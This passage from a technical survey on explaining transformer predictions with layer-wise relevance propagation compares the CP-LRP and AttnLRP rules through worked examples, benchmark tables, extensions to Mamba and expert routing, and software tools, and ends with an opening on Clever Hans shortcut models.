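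### A checklist for practitioners

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures to choices that a paper leaves unstated, such as the baseline or the modified backward rule. Someone using LRP on a new model could work through these steps:

1. Write down the question. Whether the model depends on a feature and whether the feature predicts the target are different questions, and LRP addresses only the model.
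2. Record the rule and constants for every layer, the starting output, the treatment of biases and the way of combining colour channels.
3. Compute maps for two different classes on the same input and compare them before scaling, with their signs. If they are nearly proportional, replace the positive rule, at least in the upper layers, or explain the difference between the two logits.
4. Randomise the top layers and check that the map changes. Treat the result as a pass or a fail, not as a score.
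5. Plot the MoRF and LeRF curves with at least two kinds of replacement, and include a random order for comparison. If the ranking of methods depends on the replacement, the test has not settled which is best.
6. Where possible, build a version of the task with a known answer, for example by planting a mark in some training images. Choose the rules on one part of the data and report the results on another.
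7. When a map points to a suspicious feature, count how often it occurs with each class, then add it to or remove it from real inputs and see whether the output changes.
8. Before drawing conclusions about the data, retrain the model several times and check that the same features stand out.

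## Carrying relevance through a transformer

The propagation rules described so far need fixed weights, but a transformer doesn't have them in its normalisation steps or where it multiplies activations together. The rules now used for these parts date from 2022 and 2024 and followed several earlier attempts.

### Why gradient times input fails

In a ReLU network without biases, gradient times input gives the same scores as the basic rule, and they add up to the output. In a transformer they don't, and normalisation is the clearest case. Take the vector $x=(3,4)$, which has length 5, and look at the first entry of the normalised vector, $y=x_1/\lVert x\rVert=3/5$. Raising $x_1$ also raises the length, so the gradients are

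$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_1}=\frac15-\frac{3\cdot3}{125}=0.128,\qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_2}=-\frac{3\cdot4}{125}=-0.096$$

Multiplying the gradients by the inputs gives scores of 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to zero although the output is 0.6. The sum is zero for every vector because it measures how the output responds when all entries are scaled by the same factor, and such scaling doesn't change the normalised output. Doubling both entries, for example, leaves it at 0.6.

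Real normalisation layers add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the variance so that they never divide by zero. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved that the share of relevance that survives a normalisation layer under gradient times input is

$$1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}$$

With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of one millionth, about one millionth of the relevance passes through the normalisation. In a Llama-type model the last normalisation comes directly before the logits, so the relevance scores at the end of the residual stream add up to almost zero however large the logit is.

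Attention has the opposite problem. Suppose a head reads two tokens whose values are the single numbers 4 and −4, with attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Its output is $3-1=2$. The weights come from a softmax over two attention scores, $\ln 3\approx1.10$ and 0. Gradient times input assigns 3 and −1 to the values, which already add up to the output. But the gradient also flows through the softmax. The derivative of the output with respect to the first score is 1.5, so that score receives $1.5\times1.10=1.65$. The score is the product of a query and a key, and gradient times input gives the full 1.65 to each of them. The values, the query and the key together receive 5.30 for an output of 2.

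Ali and colleagues showed that the excess is twice a covariance between the attention scores and the token vectors, weighted by the gradient above the head. The covariance differs from head to head, so some heads count for too much in the final map and others for too little.

### Attempts from 2017 to 2021

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, applied LRP to translation networks that used attention but were not yet transformers. They computed how much each word contributed to any hidden state, partly to analyse translation errors. Their rule for a product divides relevance in proportion to the factors, so in 2 times 3 the 2 gets two fifths and the 3 gets three fifths. This works badly when the factors have opposite signs. For example, a weight of 0.25 and a value of −0.24 add up to 0.01, so they receive 25 and −24 times the incoming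 relevance.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, used these rules on a translation transformer with 48 attention heads in its encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. They carried relevance from the logit of the predicted word back to the heads, but not on to the input words. For each head, they added up the relevance of its neurons and divided by the total for the layer, which hides any relevance that the rules gain or lose on the way. In every layer, a few heads had much more relevance than the rest.

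Most of these heads also concentrated their attention on one token, such as the previous or next word. The one clear exception was the most relevant head in the first layer, which spread its attention widely, so a ranking by attention weights would have missed it. Voita and colleagues found that it attends to the rarest words in a sentence. On film subtitles, it pointed to the rarest token in 66% of the sentences that contained a reasonably rare one.

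They checked the ranking with a separate method that removes heads during further training. It removed the heads with recognisable functions last. For English to Russian, removing 38 of the 48 heads reduced the translation score by 0.15 BLEU points, a negligible loss. This is good evidence that the relevance of whole heads was roughly right. It is weaker evidence for the relevance of individual words, where errors in the rules cannot average out.

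Another line of work started from the attention weights. Attention rollout averages the weights over the heads of each layer, adds the identity matrix to represent the skip connection, and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. The result is the same for every class, and a token can receive a lot of attention without mattering for the prediction, as *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) points out. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) made rollout depend on the class by weighting each attention matrix with gradients and LRP-style relevance, keeping the positive part, and then multiplying across layers.

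They also proved that applying the basic rule to both factors of a matrix product distributes the relevance twice, and they rescaled the results to correct for this. In a 2021 follow-up paper, the same three researchers dropped relevance and weighted the attention matrices with the gradient alone, which gave more faithful maps in some layers. Maps of this type cannot show evidence against a class, and they do not cover neurons outside the attention weights.

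*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) explained why these methods are also numerically unstable. Chefer and colleagues passed relevance through the softmax unchanged. In the example above, the second attention weight is 0.25 but its score is 0. If the weight has a relevance of −0.5, the score also receives −0.5, and the next step down divides this by the score, which is zero. A 2021 rule by Voita, Sennrich and Titov has the same weakness because it spreads part of the relevance evenly over all scores. When Achtibat and colleagues applied either rule to a question about Mount Everest answered by LLaMA 2, the relevances reached $10^{15}$ in size. With stable rules they stayed between −4 and 4.

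### CP-LRP

Ali and colleagues, a team from Tel Aviv and Berlin that included Montavon and Müller, proposed to treat the troublesome factors as constants while computing the explanation. The attention weights $A_{ts}$ then act like the fixed weights of a linear layer, and the basic rule applies:

$$R(v_s)=\sum_t\frac{A_{ts}\,v_s}{\sum_{s'}A_{ts'}\,v_{s'}}\,R(o_t)$$

The method also treats the divisor in the normalisation step as a constant. LayerNorm, an older type of normalisation, first subtracts the mean, but this operation is linear, so the basic rule covers it. Later papers call the method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation.

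In the normalisation example, the divisor stays at 5, so $x_1$ receives $3/5=0.6$ and $x_2$ receives 0. The scores now add up to the output, but because the divisor is frozen, they omit the effect of $x_2$ on it. Setting $x_2$ to zero would shorten the vector and raise the output from 0.6 to 1.

In the attention example, the values receive 3 and −1, while the attention scores, the query and the key receive nothing. The method therefore explains what information a head moved but not why it took the information from that token. Arras and others had already done something similar in recurrent networks, giving all the relevance of a gated product to the signal and none to the gate.

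Ali and colleagues confirmed on two trained models that the scores conserve relevance. However, the early code used the new rules only inside the attention blocks and left the ordinary gradient in the feed-forward blocks, as Arras and colleagues note in their 2025 comparison. Smooth activation functions don't conserve relevance under gradient times input. For example, SiLU turns an input of 1 into 0.73, but its gradient there is 0.93, so gradient times input gives 0.93. Eberle and others produced the first implementation for a complete transformer in 2023.

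### AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute developed AttnLRP so that relevance would also reach the queries and keys. It keeps the frozen divisor of CP-LRP and the epsilon rule for linear layers, but treats products and the softmax differently.

#### Products

A product of $N$ factors gives each of them an equal share of the relevance:

$$R_i=\frac1N\,R$$

In the product 2 × 3 = 6, each factor receives half, or 3. Achtibat and colleagues derive this equal split in two ways. In a first-order Taylor expansion at the actual input, each factor's term equals the whole product, so the terms for $N$ factors add up to $N$ times the product. A correction term removes the excess, and dividing it evenly among the factors leaves each with $1/N$ of the product. Shapley values give the same result if an absent factor counts as zero, because the product is then zero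 whichever factor is missing.

For attention, the epsilon rule first divides the relevance of a head's output among the terms $A_{ts}v_s$. Half of each term's relevance then goes to the attention weight $A_{ts}$ and half to the value $v_s$. In the example, the values receive 1.5 and −0.5, and the attention weights receive the same amounts.

#### The softmax

The remaining relevance, 1 in total, now has to pass from the attention weights to the raw attention scores. Achtibat and colleagues expand the softmax at the actual input. If $z_i$ are the scores and $A_i$ the weights, the expansion of one weight is

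$$A_j=A_j\Big(z_j-\sum_i A_i z_i\Big)+b_j$$

where $b_j$ is whatever the linear terms fail to explain. The rule that follows is

$$R(z_i)=z_i\Big(R(A_i)-A_i\sum_j R(A_j)\Big)$$

The first score receives $1.10\times(1.5-0.75\times1)=0.82$, and the second receives 0 because its value is 0. This rule never gives relevance to a score of zero, which avoids the division by zero that spoiled the earlier methods. The 0.82 then splits in half again, between the query and the key.

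The other 0.18 goes to the terms $b_j$, and LRP does not pass it on. The linear terms account for only 0.21 of the first weight's 0.75, so $b_1$ is 0.54 and receives 0.54/0.75 of that weight's relevance, or 1.09. For the second weight, $b_2$ is 0.46 and receives −0.91, which brings the total to 0.18.

Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss by comparing $b_j$ to a bias. A softmax over $N$ scores of zero still outputs $1/N$ for each, so part of every attention weight does not come from the scores. This argument is reasonable in general, but it explains none of the 0.18 lost here. With both scores at zero, the head would weight 4 and −4 equally and output 0, so the loss comes entirely from approximating a curved function with a straight line.

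| Method | Values | Attention scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3, −1 | 1.65, 0 | 3.65 |
| CP-LRP | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 2 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5, −0.5 | 0.82, 0 | 1.82 |
| Effect of setting to zero | 3, −1 | 2, 0 | 4 |

Setting the first attention score to zero reduces the output from 2 to 0. CP-LRP gives this score no relevance, and AttnLRP gives it a relevance less than half the size of that drop.

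A head loses more relevance as its attention weights become more concentrated. If the scores are 10 and 0, the first weight is almost exactly 1 and the output is almost 4. The attention weights receive a relevance of 2, but only about 0.002 of it reaches the scores, because the gradient of a saturated softmax is close to zero. The head therefore passes on about half of the relevance it received. Achtibat and colleagues describe this effect for a softmax at the output of a model, where it would stop relevance completely, and suggest raising the temperature, which divides the scores, to make the probabilities more even. They consider the effect harmless inside attention, since half the relevance still travels through the values. But as a result, AttnLRP passes the least relevance to queries and keys in the heads with the most concentrated attention.

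#### Normalisation and activation functions

An activation function such as SiLU has one input and one output, so the input receives all the relevance. Achtibat and colleagues call this the identity rule. They also use it for normalisation, deriving it from deep Taylor decomposition. They expand at zero because, in an expansion at the actual input, the correction term would absorb nearly all the relevance. At zero, only one input affects each output, and they add the correction term to that input's share, so the relevance passes through unchanged.

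AttnLRP's derivation of the normalisation rule is weak. At zero the divisor shrinks to the tiny stabiliser, so the slope there is enormous and says little about how the network behaves at the actual input. The correction term has to make up the difference, and the rule follows only because this term is assigned back to the same input. AttnLRP expands products and the softmax around the actual input, but normalisation around zero. It divides the correction term evenly in products, returns it to the input in normalisation, and discards it in the softmax. Sixt and Landgraf objected that deep Taylor decomposition leaves such choices open, and AttnLRP uses that freedom. The support for its particular choices comes from the experiments.

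#### Gated blocks and image models

The feed-forward block of a Llama-type model multiplies an activated gate by a second vector. AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between the two here as well. If the gate's input is 1 and the other factor is 2, the product is 1.46, and each factor receives 0.73. Ali and colleagues had not discussed such blocks, so Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP to them for comparison by freezing the gate, which gives all 1.46 to the other factor.

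The epsilon rule is enough for the linear layers of language models, but vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat these like tokens, produce noisy relevance maps without the gamma rule. The gamma rule from the earlier sections assumes that a neuron's sum is positive, as it always is when a ReLU is active. Sums in a transformer can be negative, so AttnLRP strengthens the contributions that have the same sign as the sum. For example, contributions of −4 and 3 add up to −1, and with $\gamma=1$ they become −8 and 3, which gives shares of 1.6 and −0.6. Achtibat and colleagues searched for the best values of $\gamma$ and found 0.25 for convolutions and 0.05 for most other linear layers, but warn that other models may need different values. When speed matters, they recommend propagating no relevance through the softmax in standard vision transformers, as in CP-LRP.

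### One backward pass with constants

As with the earlier rules, automatic differentiation can do most of the work. Ali and colleagues had noticed that CP-LRP is simply gradient times input on a network in which the attention weights and the divisors count as constants. PyTorch has a function for this, called detach, which stops the gradient from flowing through a number without changing the number itself. Arras and colleagues gave a full set of proofs for this approach and extended it to AttnLRP. For a product of two activations, they replace $z_az_b$ with

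$$\tfrac12\,z_az_b+\big[\tfrac12\,z_az_b\big]_{\text{const}}$$

The sum is unchanged, but the gradient with respect to $z_a$ is now $\tfrac12z_b$. Multiplying it by $z_a$ gives half of the product, as the rule for products requires. The softmax needs no change, because AttnLRP's softmax rule is the same as gradient times input.

| Operation | Held constant for CP-LRP | Held constant for AttnLRP |
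|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | Nothing | Nothing |
| Normalisation | Divisor | Divisor |
| Activation function | Ratio of output to input | Ratio of output to input |
| Attention weight times value | Attention weight | Half of the product |
| Softmax | Receives no relevance | Nothing |
| Gated feed-forward block | Activated gate | Half of the product |

A user makes these replacements, passes the text through the model, and runs an ordinary backward pass from the logit of interest. Multiplying each entry of a token's embedding by its gradient and adding up the products gives the token's relevance. The same multiplication at any other layer gives the relevance of that layer's neurons.

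In the normalisation example, the altered gradients are 0.2 and 0, and multiplying them by 3 and 4 gives 0.6 and 0. In the attention example under AttnLRP, the altered gradients of the two values are half their attention weights, or 0.375 and 0.125, and multiplying them by 4 and −4 gives 1.5 and −0.5.

Arras and colleagues found their version 1.8 to 2 times as fast as the original AttnLRP code on a BERT model, and about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B. Memory is the limit for long texts and large models, because the backward pass needs the stored activations. Achtibat and colleagues point out that a program can recompute them instead. This takes one extra forward pass, and memory then grows only with the square root of the number of layers. Methods that remove one token at a time need little memory but a new forward pass for every token.

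The simple form is also used outside language. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies it to transformers that forecast time series, and averages the size of the relevance over many examples to estimate which variables influence which. You and colleagues criticise the rule for products because its scores can differ between two ways of coding the same computation.

### The relevance of position

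A transformer on its own would treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, so models add information about position. Older models add a position vector to each token's embedding. Llama and most current models use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, so the match between them depends on how far apart the two tokens are. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) pointed out that none of the existing LRP methods for transformers gave positional information any relevance of its own.

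For added position vectors the remedy is the epsilon rule. If an entry of the first layer's input is 4, made up of 3 from the embedding $E$ and 1 from the position vector $P$, and has a relevance of 2, the embedding receives 1.5 and the position 0.5:

$$R(P)=\frac{P}{P+E+\epsilon}\,R(P+E)$$

Bakish and colleagues prove that ignoring the relevance assigned to position violates conservation, but this depends on what counts as the input. Ali and colleagues added up the relevance of $P+E$, the sum of the positional and word embeddings, which loses no relevance but credits the word with the effect of its position in the sentence.

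Rotary encoding acts inside every attention layer, so Bakish and colleagues give each token a separate position entry for each layer. Half the relevance of each rotated query and key goes to the rotation. This requires a method like AttnLRP, because under CP-LRP the queries and keys have no relevance to pass on. For the final map, Bakish and colleagues add up only the positive relevance of each token's embedding and position entries. The rules conserve relevance until this step, but dropping the negative relevance breaks conservation and removes evidence against the prediction from the map.

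In their image examples, positional relevance covered objects more completely than AttnLRP's more fragmented maps. They also report that position scores alone did better than standard methods in some tests. This surprising result suggests that a map of words or patches alone can miss much of what a transformer relies on.

### Recurrent layers and expert routing

Some recent models replace part of their attention layers with state-space layers, of which Mamba is the best-known example. Such a layer keeps a running state and updates it with each token:

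$$h_t=A_t\,h_{t-1}+B_t\,x_t$$

In Mamba, $A_t$ and $B_t$ depend on the current token, so the layer can vary how much of its state it keeps. This creates the same difficulty as attention, since both factors of each product depend on the input. MambaLRP, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues published in 2024, treats $A_t$ and $B_t$ as constants, as CP-LRP does with attention weights, and halves the relevance at the layer's multiplicative gate. If the old state is 4, $A_t$ is 0.5 and the new token adds 1, the new state is 3. Two thirds of its relevance go to the old state and one third to the token. The method has the same drawback as CP-LRP, in that a token that makes the layer discard everything before it gets no relevance for doing so.

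Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains several feed-forward networks, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token, keeps the highest few, and adds up their outputs, weighted by a softmax over the scores. This has the same form as attention, with experts in place of tokens. If two experts output 4 and −4 and their router scores are $\ln3$ and 0, AttnLRP assigns relevance 1.5 and −0.5 to the expert outputs and 0.82 to the first router score. Achtibat and colleagues tested this on Mixtral 8x7B and found that including the router's relevance clearly improved the results. An expert that the router left out receives no relevance, so the map does not show why it was left out.

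### Software

Because the rules apply to particular operations, someone has to adapt the code to each new model. LXT, the AttnLRP software from the Heinrich Hertz Institute, now offers an efficient version alongside the original explicit one, which its documentation describes as slow. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) reports that LXT supports the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers, and needs a modified copy of each model's code. According to the documentation, LRP is patented and free only for personal and scientific use, so a company would have to settle the licensing before using it in a product.

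Lee and Millan Arias, at the University of Waterloo, built DynamicLRP to avoid this work. To compute gradients, deep-learning software records every calculation as a graph of basic operations, such as additions and matrix products. DynamicLRP attaches a propagation rule to each kind of operation rather than to each kind of layer, and 47 rules cover most models.

The main obstacle is that the software stores only the values used to compute gradients. The gradient of $a+b$ is 1 with respect to each term, so the software keeps neither, but LRP needs both to split the relevance between them. When DynamicLRP reaches such an addition, it postpones the split and continues down the graph until it finds an operation that did store its result. It recomputes $a$ and $b$ from there, makes the split, and applies the rules for the operations it passed. Lee and Millan Arias call the placeholder for a postponed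 split a promise. They prove that the extra work does not change how the running time grows with the size of the model.

DynamicLRP's rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including Llama, Mamba, the speech recogniser Whisper and a system that reads charts. This coverage does not show that the resulting maps are right, and the quality of the maps was tested on only four models, none of which was Mamba. On a vision transformer, DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP's results when set to use similar rules. It was faster, at 9.7 images per second against 6.0, but needed more memory.

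Users of general software also still have to choose the rules. For an addition, Lee and Millan Arias propose dividing relevance between the terms in proportion to their absolute values, as Otsuki and colleagues did for ResNet. In a transformer this affects every residual connection, so a block that lowered the sum can still receive positive relevance.

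## Choosing among the transformer variants

CP-LRP sends an attention head's relevance only through the values, while AttnLRP gives half of it to the attention weights. Neither method has performed better overall in tests published since 2024. The better choice depends on the model and on what the user wants to know.

### AttnLRP's tests in 2024

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on models that were current in 2024. For a vision transformer (ViT-B-16) and LLaMA 2 7B, they removed pixels or tokens in order of relevance and measured the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves. For Mixtral 8x7B and Flan-T5-XL, they used SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short texts with known answer locations. The score is the share of correctly answered questions for which the most relevant token lay inside the answer.

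| Method | ViT, ImageNet | LLaMA 2, film reviews | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, SQuAD | Flan-T5, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

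AttnLRP came first or tied for first in every column, but its vision result has little to do with how it handles attention. AttnLRP used the gamma rule there, while CP-LRP used the epsilon rule. When Achtibat and colleagues used the gamma rule for CP-LRP as well, its score rose from 2.53 to 6.06. They had picked the gamma values with a perturbation test, so both methods' gamma-rule scores are best cases.

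The SQuAD score assumes that the model relies only on the answer, which Achtibat and colleagues concede is not quite true. AtMan, which suppresses attention to one token at a time and records the change in output, matched the full extent of the answer better than AttnLRP on Mixtral (an overlap of 0.83 against 0.72).

They also started from CP-LRP and switched to AttnLRP's rules one type of layer at a time:

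| Rules | LLaMA 2, film reviews | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP throughout | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| AttnLRP in attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 |
| Also in gated feed-forward blocks | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 |
| Also in expert routing | | | 0.96 |

About half of the advantage on LLaMA 2 comes from the gated blocks, and more than half on Mixtral comes from the gates and routing. The CP-LRP baseline here freezes the gates. A user could instead freeze only the attention weights and halve the relevance at the gates, as in MambaLRP. The experiment didn't test this combination because it changed the attention rule first.

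### Finding the subject of a verb

The 2025 benchmark by Arras and colleagues tests explanations on subject-verb agreement, where the right answer is known. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because of "keys", so a good explanation of why the model predicted "are" rather than "is" should point to "keys". The benchmark has about 29,000 samples from real text, in which a parser, a program that analyses grammar, identified each verb's subject. Arras and colleagues scored only the cases where the model predicted the correct verb form.

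An earlier benchmark of this kind had marked the first subject in the sentence, even if it belonged to a different verb. Correcting these labels raised ALTI-Logit's score on the small GPT-2 model from about 0.60 to 0.81. ALTI-Logit also divides up the logit and holds the attention weights constant, but it does not pass contributions back through the feed-forward blocks.

The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the subject always has the highest relevance and 0.5 if it always comes second. "Gradient" here means the size of the gradient for each token.

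| Model | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit | Gradient | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.64 | 0.71 | | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| BERT large | 0.52 | 0.58 | | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

AttnLRP does much better than the other methods on Llama, but on GPT-2 it does worse than both methods that freeze the attention weights. On BERT it beats CP-LRP but is hardly better than the plain gradient, which does no better than chance on the larger Llama model. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the model families differ. Gated blocks can't be the whole reason, because neither BERT nor GPT-2 has them and the two models give opposite results. The GPT-2 result is more credible because it comes from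 the institute that developed AttnLRP.

The parser makes some mistakes, and a model may choose the right verb form by using other words in the sentence. Arras and colleagues also tried a measure that requires positive relevance on the subject and zero or negative relevance on every other word. Both LRP variants scored below chance on this measure for all six models. A positive score on a word therefore does not show that the word decided the verb form, and the ranking of the words is more informative than the sign of their scores.

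### The order of multiplication

You and colleagues raised a more basic objection to AttnLRP in October 2025. If two networks compute the same function, an explanation method should give both the same scores, a requirement called implementation invariance. AttnLRP's rule for products violates it. Take $2\times3\times4=24$ and halve the relevance at each multiplication:

| Order | Relevance of 2 | Relevance of 3 | Relevance of 4 |
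|---|---|---|---|
| $(2\times3)\times4$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| $2\times(3\times4)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |

You et al. then tested the rule on a small attention network without a softmax, which multiplies three matrices (queries, keys and values). The result is the same whichever pair is multiplied first. They trained the network on small images of handwritten digits, where it reached 85% accuracy, and ran it in both orders with the same weights. The outputs were identical, but AttnLRP's maps for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79. Neither set of maps agreed with the leave-one-out effects of the pixels (correlations of 0.07 and −0.07). Integrated gradients gave identical maps for both versions, but their correlation with the leave-one-out effects was −0.37, so giving the same maps for both orders does not make a method accurate.

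In an ordinary transformer, the softmax sits between the two multiplications and fixes their order. You and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a direct test there. The problem is therefore unlikely to make two runs of the same model disagree, but it shows that AttnLRP's equal split is partly a convention, so part of a token's score reflects how the designers arranged the calculation.

AttnLRP can already resolve the ambiguity in the simple example by treating 24 as a single product of three factors, which gives each factor 8 regardless of order. You et al. similarly suggest propagating relevance through larger parts of the attention block in one step, but they have not developed such a rule. CP-LRP avoids the ambiguity by giving all 24 to the factor that acts as the value and nothing to the other two, although removing either of them has just as large an effect.

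### Agreement with leave-one-out effects

You et al. also compared the two variants on BERT models that classify film reviews as positive or negative, using single sentences from SST and whole reviews from IMDB. They masked one token at a time, recorded the change in the logit, and calculated how closely each method's scores correlated with these changes. They also measured the area between the perturbation curves.

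| Method | SST: correlation | SST: curves | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On single sentences, CP-LRP scores correlate far better with the leave-one-out effects than AttnLRP scores do. AttnLRP does slightly better on the perturbation curves because it is better at finding the most important words. Removing those words first lowers the average output to 0.05, compared with 0.22 for CP-LRP. CP-LRP is better at finding words that don't matter, which is the other half of the curve score. On whole reviews, the two methods correlate almost equally with the leave-one-out effects, and CP-LRP has the better curves.

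The last row of the table suggests caution about using leave-one-out effects as the standard. On whole reviews, ranking tokens by these effects gives less than half the curve score of either LRP variant. A long review usually expresses its opinion several times, so removing one "terrible" changes the output little. A relevance map can therefore correlate poorly with leave-one-out effects without being faulty. Masking a token may also produce an input unlike anything in the training text.

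For a sentence of 20 words, a user can compute the leave-one-out effects directly with 20 extra runs of the model. A fast approximation is most useful for long texts, where both variants had a correlation of only about 0.25.

#### The softmax rule

You et al. attribute much of the disagreement to AttnLRP's softmax rule, which replaces a curved function with a straight line. Suppose a head reads two tokens with values 4 and 0, and both attention scores are 10. The weights are equal and the output is 2. The rule gives the first score a relevance of 5 and the second −5. Setting the first score to zero would lower the output by 2, and setting the second to zero would raise it by 2, so the rule overstates both effects. If both scores are 1, the rule understates the effects, giving 0.5 and −0.5 when setting either score to zero would change the output by about 0.9.

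To find out where this matters, You and colleagues froze the attention weights in only some of BERT's 12 layers. On single sentences, freezing the last six layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly better than freezing all 12. Freezing the first six raised it only to 0.29. They conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers.

Their IMDB results fit this less well. Freezing the weights in only the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, although it improved the perturbation curves. The highest correlation, 0.30, came from freezing the first seven, eight or nine layers. Mixing the two variants can clearly beat both, since using AttnLRP's rule in only the first layer gave the best curve score on single sentences (0.98). But You and colleagues found this mixture by trying many combinations on the same data, and it brought almost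 no gain on whole reviews.

### Adding positional relevance

Bakish and colleagues extended AttnLRP to give relevance to positions as well as tokens. They compared the two methods on a LLaMA 2 7B model trained to classify film reviews, using two perturbation procedures. In the first, their method raised the area under the activation curve (higher is better) from 0.779 to 0.796 and lowered the error measure (lower is better) from 7.63 to 6.52. Position scores alone reached 0.771 and 6.79, about as good as AttnLRP's token scores.

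The gain depends on collecting positional relevance layer by layer and keeping only the positive part. Without this step, the method did worse than AttnLRP on three of the four measures. The largest reported gain, a 51% lower error on the small model TinyLlama, came from the version that uses position alone, while the full method reduced the error by 39%.

The improvements on LLaMA 3 8B were smaller. The activation score rose from 0.365 to 0.377 on multiple-choice questions and from 0.559 to 0.562 on predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles. On images, the method was always better at finding patches that did not matter, but it was worse than AttnLRP at finding the most important patches in three of six comparisons.

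Positional relevance is worth adding when word order or image layout may matter to the prediction, but it is a poor choice for finding evidence against the prediction.

### Uses in 2026

Two recent applications use AttnLRP to change a model's behaviour, which tests the scores in another way. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) addresses models that describe an image incorrectly because they rely too much on the text. Before each new word, the method adjusts the model's keys and values to increase the relevance of the image tokens, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions too much. It then discards the adjustment.

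LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture rose from 79.8% to 87.9%, compared with 87.0% for the best competing remedy. The share of sentences that mentioned an object not in the picture fell from 52% to 42.7%, though the captions also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were there. Relevance is evidently useful for steering a model, but these comparisons were with other remedies for hallucination, so they give little evidence on whether CP-LRP would have worked as well.

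In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) looked for neurons in LLaMA 2 7B that matter for one language in particular. They computed the relevance of feed-forward neurons on texts in English, Chinese and Vietnamese, picked those whose relevance was unusually concentrated in one language, and switched them off. The score they used is high if the model then gets much worse in the target language but not in the others.

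| Target language | Neurons chosen by relevance | Neurons chosen by activation | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Vietnamese | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Chinese | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

Selecting neurons by relevance worked much better than selecting them by activation, but for Chinese it did worse than a random choice. The selected neurons were also less specific to one language than the scores suggest. Switching off the "Vietnamese" neurons lowered accuracy on an English test from 45.8% to 35.2%, about as much as switching off the "English" ones (34.8%). For selecting neurons, AttnLRP has one clear advantage over CP-LRP with frozen gates, which gives no relevance to the neurons that compute the gate.

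### Which variant for which purpose

| Purpose | Choice | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking the words behind a prediction, Llama-type model | AttnLRP | Part of the lead comes from the gates |
| The same, GPT-2 | CP-LRP, or ALTI-Logit if token scores are enough | Nobody knows why GPT-2 differs |
| The same, BERT | Either | The tests disagree |
| Image transformers | Either, with the gamma rule | Gamma needs tuning for each model |
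| Why a head attended to a token | AttnLRP | The softmax rule can be far off |
| The effect of deleting a word | Delete it and rerun the model | Too slow for long texts |

Only AttnLRP assigns relevance to the queries and keys, and the two-token example above shows that this relevance can be more than twice the true effect. A user should check it by changing the attention score and running the model again.

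With the implementation based on constants, switching variants changes only a few operations, so a user can compute both maps for the same text. If the maps differ on an important word, the user can test that word by removing or replacing it. For a model family outside these benchmarks, a test on a few hundred sentences with a known answer, such as which noun is the subject of a verb, is a better guide than results from another family.

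## Finding models that are right for the wrong reason

Relevance maps are especially useful for correct predictions, because a correct answer gives people no reason to examine how the model reached it. The horse Clever Hans amazed Berlin in the early 1900s by seeming to do arithmetic. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a 2026 review, recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to small changes in his handler's expression and posture. Hans could not answer when he could not see the person's face, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024). In machine learning, a Clever Hans strategy is a decision rule that gives correct answers by relying on a feature unrelated to the task.

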